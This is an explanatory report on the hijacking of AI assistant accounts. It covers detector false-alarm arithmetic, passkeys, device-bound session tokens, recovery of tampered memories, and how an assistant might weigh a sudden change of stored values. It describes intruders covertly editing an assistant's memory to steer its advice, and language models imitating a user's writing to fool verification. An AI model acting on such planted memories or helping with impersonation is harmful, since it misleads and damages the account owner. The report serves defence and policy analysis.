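To see how the rarity of hijacking affects a detector, suppose that 100 of a million sessions are hijacked, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published the share of assistant sessions that are hijacked.

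The detector catches 95 hijackers. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 sessions that belong to owners, or 9,999 sessions. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are therefore right. An employee who investigated each alarm would clear about 105 owners for every hijacker they found.

Although the detector is right at least 95% of the time about both groups, a session that sets off an alarm is still far more likely to be the owner's. An alarm is strong evidence of hijacking, because it is 95 times as likely in a hijacked session as in an owner's, but there are 9,999 owners' sessions for every hijacked one. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9,999 by 95 gives odds of only 95 to 9,999 that a session with an alarm was hijacked.

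The table shows what happens if the false alarm rate falls while the detector still catches 95 of the 100 hijackers.

| False alarm rate | Owners' sessions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

The detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 for half its alarms to be right, and none of the experiments above comes close to that rate without missing many impostors. A detector with the error rates from *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* would catch 99 of the 100 hijackers but also flag about 13,000 owners' sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

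Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose the service checks typing or writing only when a session comes from an unfamiliar device, and that this leaves 10,000 sessions, including all 100 hijacked ones. The first detector would again catch 95 hijackers but flag only 99 owners, so 49% of its alarms would be right. This assumes that the detector is just as reliable on unfamiliar devices, which is doubtful for typing rhythm, since a new phone or keyboard can change how the owner types. This combined check would also miss every hijacker who uses the owner's device.

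The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what the alarm does. At 1%, an owner with three sessions a day would set off about 11 false alarms a year. That might be tolerable if each alarm only triggered another check in the background, but not if it locked the owner out.

### Owners who seem like someone else

Some owners would get far more false alarms than others, although the example treats false alarms as random. Pasted text is a common cause. When a lawyer pastes in a client's letter, the writing is someone else's and there are no keystrokes to measure. Patel and colleagues left out prompts longer than 2,000 characters and those made up only of code or a web address, so their test avoided some of this material. Dictation also removes the typing rhythm, and the software may choose the punctuation.

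*LABBA* notes that typing rhythm varies with stress and hand position, and that a person's health can alter their speech. An account owner with a broken wrist might type slowly with one hand for six weeks. Someone who is exhausted or frightened may send short, badly spelt messages unlike their usual ones, and could be asking for urgent help.

A change of language is harder still. Patel and colleagues studied only English prompts. Pham and colleagues left other languages out of their coding data because there were so few examples that the language alone would have identified the user. An owner who has always written in English could therefore look like a stranger when they ask a question in Polish, even if they have just moved in with Polish relatives.

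The assistant may influence how its owner writes. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that people adapted some features of their language to a chatbot's style during short navigation tasks, but did not adopt the style as a whole. The effect on a detector is probably small, though a new version of the assistant that writes in a different style could slightly change the writing of many owners at once.

A detector that could always tell people apart would still have trouble with shared accounts. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), an interview study, describes owners who let family or friends use their accounts, people who split the cost of a subscription, and organisations that pay for accounts their employees use. In all these cases, a different person may start typing with permission, so it would be wrong to infer a takeover from the change of speaker alone. The detector might also learn a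 single profile from several people's writing, which would make an intruder harder to detect.

Systems that review many kinds of evidence have similar problems. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks business accounts for takeovers, using evidence such as payment patterns and whether a new advertisement fits its creator's history. One of the agent's recurring errors was mistaking harmless changes in behaviour for a takeover.

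### Hijackers who imitate the owner

A hijacker who has read the chat history has plenty of examples of the user's writing to copy. Zeng and Nini recount how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, during a cruise and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists later saw that he placed them differently from how she had.

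Hijackers can now ask a language model to imitate the account's owner. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets and had it rewrite other texts in their style. Six verification methods rejected most of the rewritten texts. Detailed instructions about the person's style did not consistently work better than a one-sentence request. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also concluded that language models struggle to imitate everyday writers.

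The imitations may have failed partly because they read like AI writing. They used a wider range of words than the people they copied, who tended to repeat themselves. For emails, LUAR rejected the imitations 69% more often than it rejected genuine emails by other people, so it can have rejected at most 59% of the genuine ones. A hijacker might therefore have done better by writing normally. An owner who pastes in a draft written by an AI could also seem like an impostor and set off a false alarm.

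Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models on the 100 reviewers whose style was most consistent. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the target author in 32.5% of attempts, while the other five averaged between 0% and 2.5%. Gemini passed largely by copying from the samples. Each set of reviews it wrote contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched them, compared with 58 matches between the people's own reviews.

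Copying was a flaw in an experiment on imitating style, but that wouldn't matter to a hijacker, who could reuse the owner's greetings and favourite phrases or paste in an old prompt and change one detail. The service could look for exact repetition, although some owners reuse their own prompts every week.

The most consistent writers were also the easiest to imitate. An account owner who writes consistently should cause fewer false alarms but gives a hijacker a clearer pattern to copy.

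These experiments probably understate the risk to an assistant account. The models had to produce hundreds of words, which gave the verification methods much more evidence than a single prompt would. Gupta and Ishihara tested models available in January 2026, and newer ones may be better mimics. They also cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate impersonation attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

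Someone's typing rhythm is harder to imitate from their chats alone, because the text doesn't record the pauses between keystrokes. But *LABBA* warns that attackers may replay recorded behaviour or generate artificial traces. Malware on the owner's computer could in principle record the rhythm along with the passwords.

A hijacker may not need to imitate the owner to make a covert edit. One false sentence in the settings gives a detector very little text, and pasting it leaves no typing rhythm to measure. The owner's own corrections may also be short and unlike their usual prompts.

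### The privacy cost of a profile for every user

To recognize hijackers by their behaviour, a service needs to know how its customers normally behave. In the example above, the million sessions might belong to hundreds of thousands of people, and the service would keep profiles of nearly all of them even though their accounts were never hijacked.

A company that can recognize its customers from a profile of their writing may also be able to identify them when they use a service that hides their names. Pham and colleagues warn of this risk. In their experiment, rewriting the prompts to disguise their style barely changed how many people they recognized. Patel and colleagues also warn of surveillance, because people may not realize that ordinary prompts can identify them.

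Hijackers and other thieves could misuse the profiles too. People can easily replace a stolen password, but they can't easily change how they type or write. A leaked typing profile might help an attacker get past the check it was made for, and perhaps similar checks at a bank.

Profiling users by their writing requires less new data than profiling them by their typing, because the owner's chat history already contains the writing. The company could wait until something else looked suspicious, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, and only then compare the new messages with the old ones. It wouldn't need to keep a permanent profile of every user, and checking fewer sessions would reduce false alarms. The comparison wouldn't work if the owner had deleted their chats.

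This approach doesn't work for typing rhythm, which seems to be the more accurate signal. The service has to record the rhythm as the person types, so it would need to start measuring owners long before it had any reason to suspect a takeover. For most people, the small chance of catching a hijacker probably doesn't justify that. Someone who fears an abusive partner might reasonably decide otherwise, which is an argument for letting owners choose whether to turn it on. But the partner could turn it off from an unlocked laptop unless the service required a fresh login to change the setting.

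## Login protections and recovery after a takeover

Companies have deployed protections for the login and the session token, because detectors based on how people write or type would wrongly flag too many owners to be much use on their own. OpenAI has tightened the login for users who ask for it. Google has begun tying session tokens to the computer where the owner signed in. Neither company has published figures on how many takeovers its measures prevent.

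### Signing in without a password

In April 2026, OpenAI announced an optional set of stricter protections for ChatGPT accounts in *Introducing Advanced Account Security*. It designed them for journalists, elected officials, political dissidents and others at higher risk of attack, but anyone with an eligible personal account can turn them on. Employer-managed accounts are excluded.

Enrolled owners sign in with a physical security key or a passkey instead of a password. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager. The website sends a challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature without receiving the secret key. An infostealer can't take a working ChatGPT password from the browser, a fake login page can't collect one, and passwords in old stealer logs stop working.

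Advanced Account Security also disables sign-in codes and account recovery by email and text message. A stealer log often includes the password to the owner's mailbox, which a hijacker could otherwise use to get into ChatGPT. ChatGPT signs the owner out of every device after enrolment, which should also remove a hijacker who is already in the account.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare takeovers of enrolled accounts with those of other accounts, so the case for the new login rests on its design. That design gives strong reason to expect protection against stolen passwords and phishing. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people who enrol are probably more careful than most users and also more likely to be targets.

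OpenAI has made the protections compulsory for some members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security researchers more capable models with fewer restrictions. From June 1, individual members using the most capable of these models had to enrol in the protections, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 1 individual members must also use a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the standard level of model access. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, announced on September 1 that the rule was in force.

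Many ordinary passkeys sync between the owner's devices through a cloud account, so someone who takes over that account might get the passkey too. A hardware-backed key stays in a physical device. The stricter rule mainly keeps thieves away from powerful models, but it also protects the members' chats and memories.

### What happens after the login

A passkey protects only the login, so it doesn't stop a hijacker who has copied a session token, as Okta points out. The shorter sessions in Advanced Account Security help here, although OpenAI doesn't say how long they last.

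If a session lasts exactly 30 days and malware copies the token at a random moment, the token will have 15 days left on average. If the session lasts one day, it will have 12 hours. Shorter sessions help most against stolen logins that criminals resell, such as the 30 logins that KELA traced to infections at least six months old. They help less against a hijacker who uses the token immediately, because copying the memory summary or changing a sentence in it takes only a few minutes.

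Shorter sessions also do little against malware that is still running, because it can copy the new token each time the owner signs in.

Enrolled owners receive an email when someone logs in to their account. A hijacker who uses a copied session token doesn't log in, so the owner may never get that email. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also sends one when an existing session appears in another country.

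Replacing a password with a passkey shuts out a partner who knew only the password. A partner who can unlock the owner's phone may still get in, because phones and computers usually approve a passkey with the same PIN or fingerprint that unlocks the screen. Andrea Clare alleges that her husband got past a fingerprint check by using her thumb while she slept.

### The risk of a permanent lockout

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* requires owners who enrol to have at least two secure sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and to save a set of single-use recovery keys. After someone enters a valid recovery key, the account stays locked for another 48 hours, which presumably gives the owner time to react if a thief entered the key.

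An owner who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account. OpenAI says its support staff can't reset the password, remove Advanced Account Security or add a new way to sign in. These limits also stop a hijacker from talking a support worker into handing over the account. They could especially harm someone who leaves an abusive home without their devices or recovery keys, because a partner who kept those devices or keys might be able to sign in while the owner can't.

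A locked-out owner may still be able to get a copy of their chats. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* sends locked-out users to the company's Privacy Portal, where they may have to prove that they own the account and should have access to its email address or phone number. A hijacker who controls the owner's mailbox might also request the chats this way. OpenAI doesn't say whether the portal checks accounts with Advanced Account Security more strictly.

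It is also unclear whether ChatGPT requires owners to log in again before adding the new keys during enrolment. OpenAI's instructions don't mention this step, though the setup page may require it. Without that check, a hijacker with an open session could enrol the account using their own keys. The owner would then be signed out everywhere, with no password or email recovery.

### Tokens that work on only one computer

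In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which encrypts sensitive browser data to stop infostealers from reading tokens, but Okta reports that infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), no operating system can reliably prevent this kind of theft with software alone. Google's newer approach is meant to make the copy useless if malware does copy a cookie.

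When the owner signs in to a website that supports device-bound session credentials, Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the computer's security chip and can't be exported. Chrome gives the public key to the website, which issues a cookie that soon expires. To get the next cookie, Chrome has to prove it still has access to the private key. A hijacker who copied the old cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

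Chrome renews the cookies in the background, so the owner benefits from very short sessions without having to sign in again. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track someone across sites.

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but give no figure and don't explain how Google measured it. Okta's batch of stealer logs doesn't show how well the protection works either. About 94% of its Google tokens were unexpired on August 2, a little over two months after Google began turning on the protection for its accounts. But many of the logs could predate that rollout, and an expiry date doesn't show whether a token would work on another computer.

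Adoption is still limited. The feature became available to websites with Chrome 145 on Windows (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). In May 2026, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* announced that it was on by default for Google Workspace users, and VPNCentral's *Google Chrome’s Device-Bound Session Credentials Are Now GA to Block Account Takeovers* reports that the rollout includes personal Google accounts. Gemini uses the Google login, so its users in Chrome on Windows should benefit. Google planned to add macOS next. The developers of Firefox and Safari had not taken a position on the feature by February, according to Chrome's launch proposal, *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026).

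Each website also has to add support on its own servers, which is why Okta still called these "early days" in August. OpenAI doesn't list device binding among the protections in Advanced Account Security, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced it for Claude. Signing in to ChatGPT with a Google account doesn't add this protection, because ChatGPT issues its own token. Google is working on an extension that would tie both sessions to the same device key.

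Smaller websites may get the feature through the ready-made login software that many of them use. In the discussion of the launch notice, Arnar Birgisson of Google called partnerships with popular web frameworks the best way to spread it. Okta found that OpenAI uses one such package, NextAuth.js, so OpenAI might find it easier to adopt the feature for ChatGPT if NextAuth.js supported it.

Device binding doesn't protect an account from malware that stays on the owner's computer, because the malware can send requests from there and the security chip will keep approving new cookies. Chrome's developers still see an advantage, since malware that is "forced to act locally" should be easier to detect. Device binding also doesn't stop a partner who uses the owner's unlocked laptop, because that is the right device. The table compares the protections.

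| Protection | Stolen password | Token copied to another computer | Malware still on the owner's computer | Person at the owner's unlocked device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or security key | Stops it | No effect | No effect on an open session | No effect on an open session |
| Shorter sessions | No effect | Reduce the time available | Little effect | Help only after the session ends |
| Login alerts | Warn the owner | May not warn | May not warn | Warn only if the person has to log in |
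| Device-bound session | No effect | Stops it once the cookie expires | Little effect | No effect |

### Removing the hijacker

An owner who finds an infostealer needs to remove it and then end the open sessions. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that stolen cookies keep working after the malware is removed. If the owner ends the sessions first, the malware could copy the new token as soon as they sign in again. An owner who can't clean the computer immediately could end the sessions from another device and stay signed out on the infected one.

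OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a page that lists each session's device, approximate location and sign-in time where available. Account owners should write these details down before ending a session, because the page doesn't show sessions that have recently ended. Logging out of all sessions can take up to 30 minutes, during which a hijacker may still be able to make changes.

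An account can be compromised even if its session list looks normal. The list leaves out connected apps, third-party sessions and sessions in Codex CLI, a command-line version of OpenAI's coding tool. A hijacker with a copied token might also appear under the owner's own session, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it handles that case. OpenAI advises owners who suspect an intruder to change their password, contact support and review their sign-in methods. That review could reveal a passkey the hijacker added to get back in later.

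### Repairing altered memories

Logging the hijacker out does not undo any covert edits. Before correcting them, the owner should copy the current memory summary, saved memories and custom instructions, since the altered wording may be the only evidence of what the hijacker did.

The owner should also check archived chats and the files in the account's Library, which OpenAI lists among the places where remembered information may appear. A hijacker could have uploaded a document, or archived a conversation to remove it from the main chat list.

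An owner who isn't sure whether the assistant's memory has been distorted can compare its answers with and without that memory. ChatGPT's temporary chat has an "Unpersonalized" setting that ignores existing memories and custom instructions. The owner could ask for investment advice there, then ask the same question in a regular chat. If only the regular chat recommends borrowing to invest, a stored memory or instruction may be responsible. Chatbots can vary their answers anyway, so it is worth asking more than once in each chat type.

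Without version history, the owner has to rewrite saved memories, custom instructions and the memory summary from an old copy or from what they remember.

If there are too many doubtful entries to check, the owner could try to rebuild the memory from their own chats. They would first save a copy of the hijacker's chats, then delete the originals and any suspicious files. Next, they would choose "Delete and turn off memory" and later turn memory back on so that ChatGPT could create new memories from the remaining chats. In the savings example, this would remove the hijacker's false claim but keep the owner's forty chats about budgets.

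OpenAI doesn't present this as a way to recover from a takeover. Deleting what the summary shows may leave other remembered details behind, and deletions don't always take effect immediately. Some accounts have a separate setting for referring to chat history, for example, and when the owner turns it off, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days. By deleting the summary's contents, the owner would also lose any accurate corrections they had typed into it but never mentioned in a chat.

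### Dating a change from exported data

Owners can request an export of their data, which may help them work out when a memory changed. They should do this before deleting any chats, because OpenAI warns that an export can't restore deleted chats. The export can take up to seven days, and ChatGPT Business and Enterprise users can't request one from the settings.

Messages in an export have a creation time, according to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide to the file format. The confirmations from the "bio" tool that Dash and colleagues searched for could therefore show an owner when ChatGPT made each update. If ChatGPT recorded at 3:14 one morning that the owner saw little point in saving money, and the account's security history showed an unfamiliar sign-in at 3:05, that would be good evidence of a covert edit. The preceding message might even show the hijacker asking for it.

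An edit in the settings doesn't involve a chat, so it would presumably leave no such confirmation. Dash and colleagues searched only conversations and did not test settings edits. Their method could still give an indirect clue, because if a saved memory doesn't match any update in the export, someone may have changed it in the settings. The memory could also have come from a chat that somebody later deleted.

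The method is even less likely to work with the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. OpenAI doesn't describe any message in a conversation that would record dreaming's background updates. Corrections typed into the memory summary are also made outside the chats. Zaman and Hoque had already noticed that newer exports no longer seemed to contain memory entries.

The exports also don't seem to include a separate record of memories. Portable AI Memory listed the files in February 2026, before the new system, and found none for saved memories or the memory summary. *ChatGPT Export Format*, another guide, doesn't list one either. OpenAI says that the download contains chat history and "other relevant account data", which could include some record of memory, but it doesn't promise a dated history of changes.

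Owners can keep a simple history by copying the memory summary, saved memories and custom instructions into a dated document every month. If a hijacker changed an entry, the owner would have the old wording and could date the change to within a month. They would still have to rule out an ordinary update by ChatGPT, perhaps by looking for a chat from that period that explains the change.

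## Arguments about how an assistant should treat a sudden change of values

Suppose that for three years, ChatGPT's memory has included a note that an account's owner is a careful saver. One evening, someone using the account writes, "Forget what I told you before about saving. I no longer care about that." ChatGPT can't use the login to decide how to respond, because the person typing is already logged in, whether or not they are the owner.

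### Three explanations for the same message

The account's owner may have changed their mind, and they don't owe a chatbot an explanation. A serious diagnosis can make a pension seem less important, and some people simply get tired of being careful.

Someone may also have manipulated the owner. A fraudster selling a fake investment might spend weeks persuading the owner that cautious people never get rich. The owner would then mean the message when they sent it, but would take it back if they understood what the fraudster was doing.

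The message may also come from someone other than the owner, in which case it shows only what that person wants the assistant to believe and is no evidence of what the owner wants. By contrast, an owner who has changed their mind is reporting their real view, and a manipulated owner is at least reporting the view they hold for now.

People have a right to revise their values because those values guide their own lives and they have to live with the results. This doesn't give someone who hijacks their account the same right, just as a person's right to tear up their own will doesn't allow a burglar to do it. This is true even if the new value is an improvement. A partner who logs in without permission and changes "doesn't want to stop smoking" to "wants to stop smoking" may have recorded a healthier wish, but it isn't the owner's. The owner could, however, give a carer permission to manage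 what the assistant remembers.

The assistant can't identify a hijacker by judging the new value, since both owners and hijackers may enter foolish or sensible ones. Manipulation and hijacking also need different remedies, because a manipulated owner would pass any identity check and might be helped more by information or a day to think.

### Obeying the latest message

The simplest policy is to do what the message asks. People usually know what they want better than an assistant can tell from a file about them, and an assistant that kept recommending savings accounts after the owner asked it to stop would be disrespectful and annoying. Most such messages presumably come from owners.

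Some developers already build assistants this way. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice assistant that puts current requests ahead of stored preferences, and stated preferences ahead of inferred ones. Once the user has rejected a preference, the system can't automatically add it again.

That last rule spares the owner from correcting the same mistake every week, but it could help a hijacker. If a hijacker rejected the entry about careful saving, the assistant could not relearn that preference from the owner's later conversations, so the owner would have to notice the change and state the preference again.

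A system that deletes old preferences makes recovery harder still. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a user lengthens their study sessions from 60 to 120 minutes, and the assistant updates its note but keeps a record of the old length. When the user confirms that the longer sessions work, the assistant deletes the note and writes a new one without the obsolete history. This keeps the notes on study sessions tidy, but after a covert edit it would destroy the evidence of what had changed.

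The argument from respect also assumes that the owner sent the message. If a stranger sent it, obeying it overrides the owner's choice.

### Favouring the long record

Another policy gives more weight to what the owner has said over the years. Forty conversations about budgets, held on different days and in different moods, are harder to fake than one sentence and less likely to result from one evening's bad mood or a fraudster's persuasion.

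*HabitusMem* (2026) develops a version of this idea. It describes a memory made up of beliefs about the user, each stored with its evidence, scope and status. The whole history of interactions shapes these beliefs, and each new interaction can revise them. If a user has repeatedly rejected a brand of wine and then asks for a bottle without naming one, the assistant should be able to work out which brand to avoid.

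But real changes can also be sudden. Someone who has just become a parent, left a religion or walked out of a marriage may want different things than they did a week earlier, and the assistant's record can only describe them as they were before. *HabitusMem* allows for this, and one of its examples of ordinary change is a user who has lost interest in a topic and asks the assistant to stop raising it.

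The paper also points out that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. A hijacker's message should carry even less weight as evidence about the user, but the system would first have to detect that someone else wrote it.

### Asking, or checking who is there

Before making a lasting change, an assistant could also ask, "Do you want me to change this permanently?" That would catch misunderstandings and give a manipulated owner a moment to reconsider. But the question goes to whoever is typing, so a hijacker can answer yes.

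To stop a hijacker, the service has to require something the hijacker may not have, such as the owner's passkey. Logging in again would usually take the owner less than a minute, and requiring it would stop someone who has only a copied session token.

Companies can demand much stronger proof. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, a privacy policy effective from July 8, 2026 allows Anthropic to ask consumer users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". The company intends to request government identification and biometric data. Techzine doesn't mention changes to memory as one of those circumstances. Asking for a passport before editing a note about savings would be excessive, and the passport would help only if Anthropic already knew the account owner's legal name.

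### Accepting the change but keeping the old entry

The assistant can also follow the new preference in the current chat without erasing the old one. An owner who has changed their mind gets the answers they want immediately, and an owner whose account was hijacked can restore the earlier entry.

Researchers have designed memory systems that could support this, though mostly to keep up with genuine changes. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that separates conditions on one task from lasting facts. If a user whose usual limit is forty dollars says "Only sixty tonight" when ordering snacks, the assistant raises the budget for that order and keeps the usual limit at forty. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved record, and the new record keeps a link to the old one.

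*CarryOn* (2026) describes a memory system for a robot assistant that also ignores one-off wishes, such as not wanting meat today. This protects the owner from a passing remark, but the system keeps only the latest value of each lasting preference, so it doesn't protect against a deliberate edit.

*EvoMemState* (2026) is stricter about preserving history. When a new preference replaces an old one, the system must store both, link them, and "never delete or rewrite the older memory". The system uses a different link for unresolved contradictions, and it could use that link for a suspicious change until the owner confirms it.

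An assistant can keep old preferences without getting worse at using current ones. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record, and it scored best overall among the methods compared on two tests of personal memory. Both tests used Qwen models, and neither result shows how well the method would resist a hijacker. The paper warns that someone could manipulate a lasting memory, and it recommends access controls and letting users inspect and correct what the system stores.

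The policy's main weakness is that users who ask the assistant to forget something sometimes want it destroyed. A person planning to leave an abusive partner may need every trace of a question about shelters to disappear. If the assistant quietly keeps a record, the partner might find it.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) distinguishes changing a stated preference from asking a system to forget a message. In its example, a student tells an advisor in March that they prefer German, then says in May that English is fine. The later statement replaces the earlier one without deleting it. If the student asks the system to forget a message, however, the system also recalculates whatever it had concluded from that message. This would be useful after a takeover because the owner could remove both a hijacker's message and the conclusions drawn from it.

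A service could ask whether the person has changed a preference or wants something private destroyed. If a preference has changed, the service could keep the old entry for a month, accessible only after a fresh login, and then delete it. If the person wants something private destroyed, the service should probably delete it at once, even though a hijacker could exploit that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

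OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as the possible sources of instructions. A hijacker typing in someone's account presumably has a user's authority, because the hijacker's messages arrive the same way as the owner's.

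Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that later instructions override earlier ones with the same authority. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake without mentioning that rule, the model should check with them. If they say they want the cake despite the rule, the model should order it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model should not check when the user wants cupcakes for their child's class.

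The message about saving would pass this test because "Forget what I told you before" mentions the earlier statement and overrides it, so the model would have no reason to check. The Spec cautions that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency. This is a sensible protection for owners, but it also helps hijackers.

OpenAI wants models to be more cautious when there are signs that an outsider has interfered. Clubic describes a model that may pay a supplier's regular bills of up to $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change. In another example, a model is applying security rules from a company's internal wiki and finds an instruction to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. It must ask before doing so, because someone may have tampered with the page.

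None of the examples from Mowshowitz and Clubic involves a stranger typing as the user. The supplier example is the closest, since a familiar party suddenly wants something different and a thief would profit from the change. By the same reasoning, a model might pause if someone using the account expressed the opposite of the owner's attitude to debt and then asked for help applying for a loan.

Other parts of the Spec could limit the damage from a false entry. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it should make the assumption visible so that the user can correct it. An owner would then be more likely to notice a false priority. Mowshowitz also describes an example in which the model has to explain a Supreme Court decision even-handedly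 to a user who once said they were a committed Democrat. A false political label should therefore have little effect unless the hijacker also asks for one-sided coverage.

These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) address unverified identity more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January. They note that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, and suggest that it imagine the range of people who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the policy that would work best for all of them. This guidance covers requests in general and doesn't settle when Claude should keep a new message from changing an old memory. Mowshowitz lists claims of authority among the unresolved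 questions in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

### When a check is worth its cost

Considering everyone who might send a message leads to a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a stranger is typing, H the harm if the assistant wrongly accepts the change, and c the cost of asking for proof. Without a check, the expected harm is p × H. If a check always exposes a stranger, it prevents that harm at a cost of c. The assistant should therefore ask when:

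p × H > c

Dividing both sides by p shows that the harm must exceed 1/p times the inconvenience of asking. In the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of owners' sessions, a flagged session has a 0.94% chance of belonging to a hijacker, so the harm must exceed about 106 times the inconvenience. If a fresh login takes the owner 30 seconds, a wrongly accepted change would have to do more damage than losing 53 minutes. An unnecessary loan would do that much damage, though a few unsuitable recipes probably wouldn't.

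The threshold depends heavily on how strong the evidence of hijacking is. The table uses the same example, in which one session in 10,000 is hijacked.

| Evidence about the session | Chance of a stranger | Harm must exceed the cost of asking by |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raised no alarm | 0.0005% | About 198,000 times |
| There is no detector | 0.01% | 10,000 times |
| Alarm, with 1% of owners' sessions wrongly flagged | 0.94% | About 106 times |
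| Alarm, with 0.1% wrongly flagged | 8.7% | About 12 times |
| Alarm, with 0.01% wrongly flagged | 49% | About twice |

The message itself may also be evidence of a hijacking. If hijackers were ten times as likely as owners to ask an assistant to forget a long-held value, the 0.94% would rise to about 8.7%, and the harm would need to be only about 12 times the cost. But the hijackers in the known cases mostly wanted free computing or a look at someone's chats, and had little reason to send such a message. Owners could even be more likely to send one.

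Many checks would miss some strangers. If a check exposes half of them, the threshold at 0.94% doubles to about 213. If the assistant only asks "Are you sure?" and one stranger in a hundred gives up, the threshold exceeds 10,000. The calculation counts only strangers, but a question that makes a manipulated owner think again has some value even if it never catches a hijacker.

Keeping the old entry reduces the harm a false one can do. Suppose a permanent false entry about saving would cost the owner $300, and they would pay 50 cents to avoid a login check. With a 0.94% chance that the entry is false, the expected loss is $2.82, so the check is worthwhile. If the owner could restore the old entry before losing more than $30, the expected loss would fall to at most 28 cents, and the assistant could accept the change without a check. This works only if the owner notices in time, which is doubtful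 given the evidence that people rarely read their saved memories.

### Objections to checking

An identity check can insult someone who has really changed. A woman who has recently transitioned might ask her assistant to stop using her old name. If it replies that this doesn't sound like her and asks her to prove who she is, it treats the person she used to appear to be as the real one. People who have stopped drinking or left a religion may also be tired of hearing their families doubt the change.

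The service can avoid much of this by choosing which changes to check based on the harm they could do rather than how surprising they are. Banks ask for a code before a large transfer even from customers who make one every month. An assistant could require a fresh login for any change that affects advice about money or medication, in either direction. The service would lose some of the evidence it could get from surprising changes, but the assistant wouldn't need an opinion about who the owner ought to be.

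The interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* give limited support for asking. None of the eight users of AI companions explicitly objected to a companion asking before it used a memory, but the researchers caution that this doesn't mean people want to confirm every use. A request for permission is also less insulting than a demand for proof of identity.

The same interviews support the worry that an assistant will hold people to their old values. One participant complained that the companion always treated them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing. If changing such a label required proof, some people would put up with the wrong label rather than go to the trouble of correcting it. This is a good reason to let the new preference take effect immediately and require the check only for deleting the old one.

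Trusting the record can also backfire if the hijacker wrote part of it. A hijacker who has used the account for six months may have left dozens of messages in favour of borrowing. When the owner returns and says that they hate debt, their message looks like the sudden change. An assistant that trusts the long record would favour the hijacker's views over the owner's.

Storing more history won't solve this unless the service also records where each entry came from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* proposes storing every remembered statement with the words that support it, and using rules to decide which sources may establish which facts. A service could also record whether each statement came from a session with a recent login. When two entries conflict, it could show both to someone who has just proved they own the account and let them choose, rather than keeping the older entry by default.

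A controlling partner is a harder case, because they may pass every check. They may know the PIN, have a fingerprint registered on the owner's phone, or stand beside the owner and insist that the owner approve the change. An identity check then exposes nobody, so by the cost rule it isn't worth even a small inconvenience. It may also do harm, because the log would show that the owner approved an edit they never wanted.

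This kind of pressure also makes manipulation harder to distinguish from hijacking, because the owner may enter a change that the partner worded. Keeping the old entry helps only if the partner can't find and delete it. Notifying a trusted friend might help some owners, though it could also alert a partner who reads the friend's messages or provoke a confrontation. The most reliable protection may be for the assistant to give sound advice whatever its memory contains, for example by explaining the cost of a loan even to someone whose profile lists them as not minding debt.

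### Instructions given in advance

An owner could decide beforehand which changes require proof of identity. They might tell the service, "Don't change anything you remember about my savings unless I have just signed in with my security key."

Philosophers have long discussed whether people can bind their future selves in this way. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its central example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The sailors should clearly follow the earlier order, because Ulysses knows that the song will impair his judgment for a short time, and he will be glad of the ropes once the ship has passed.

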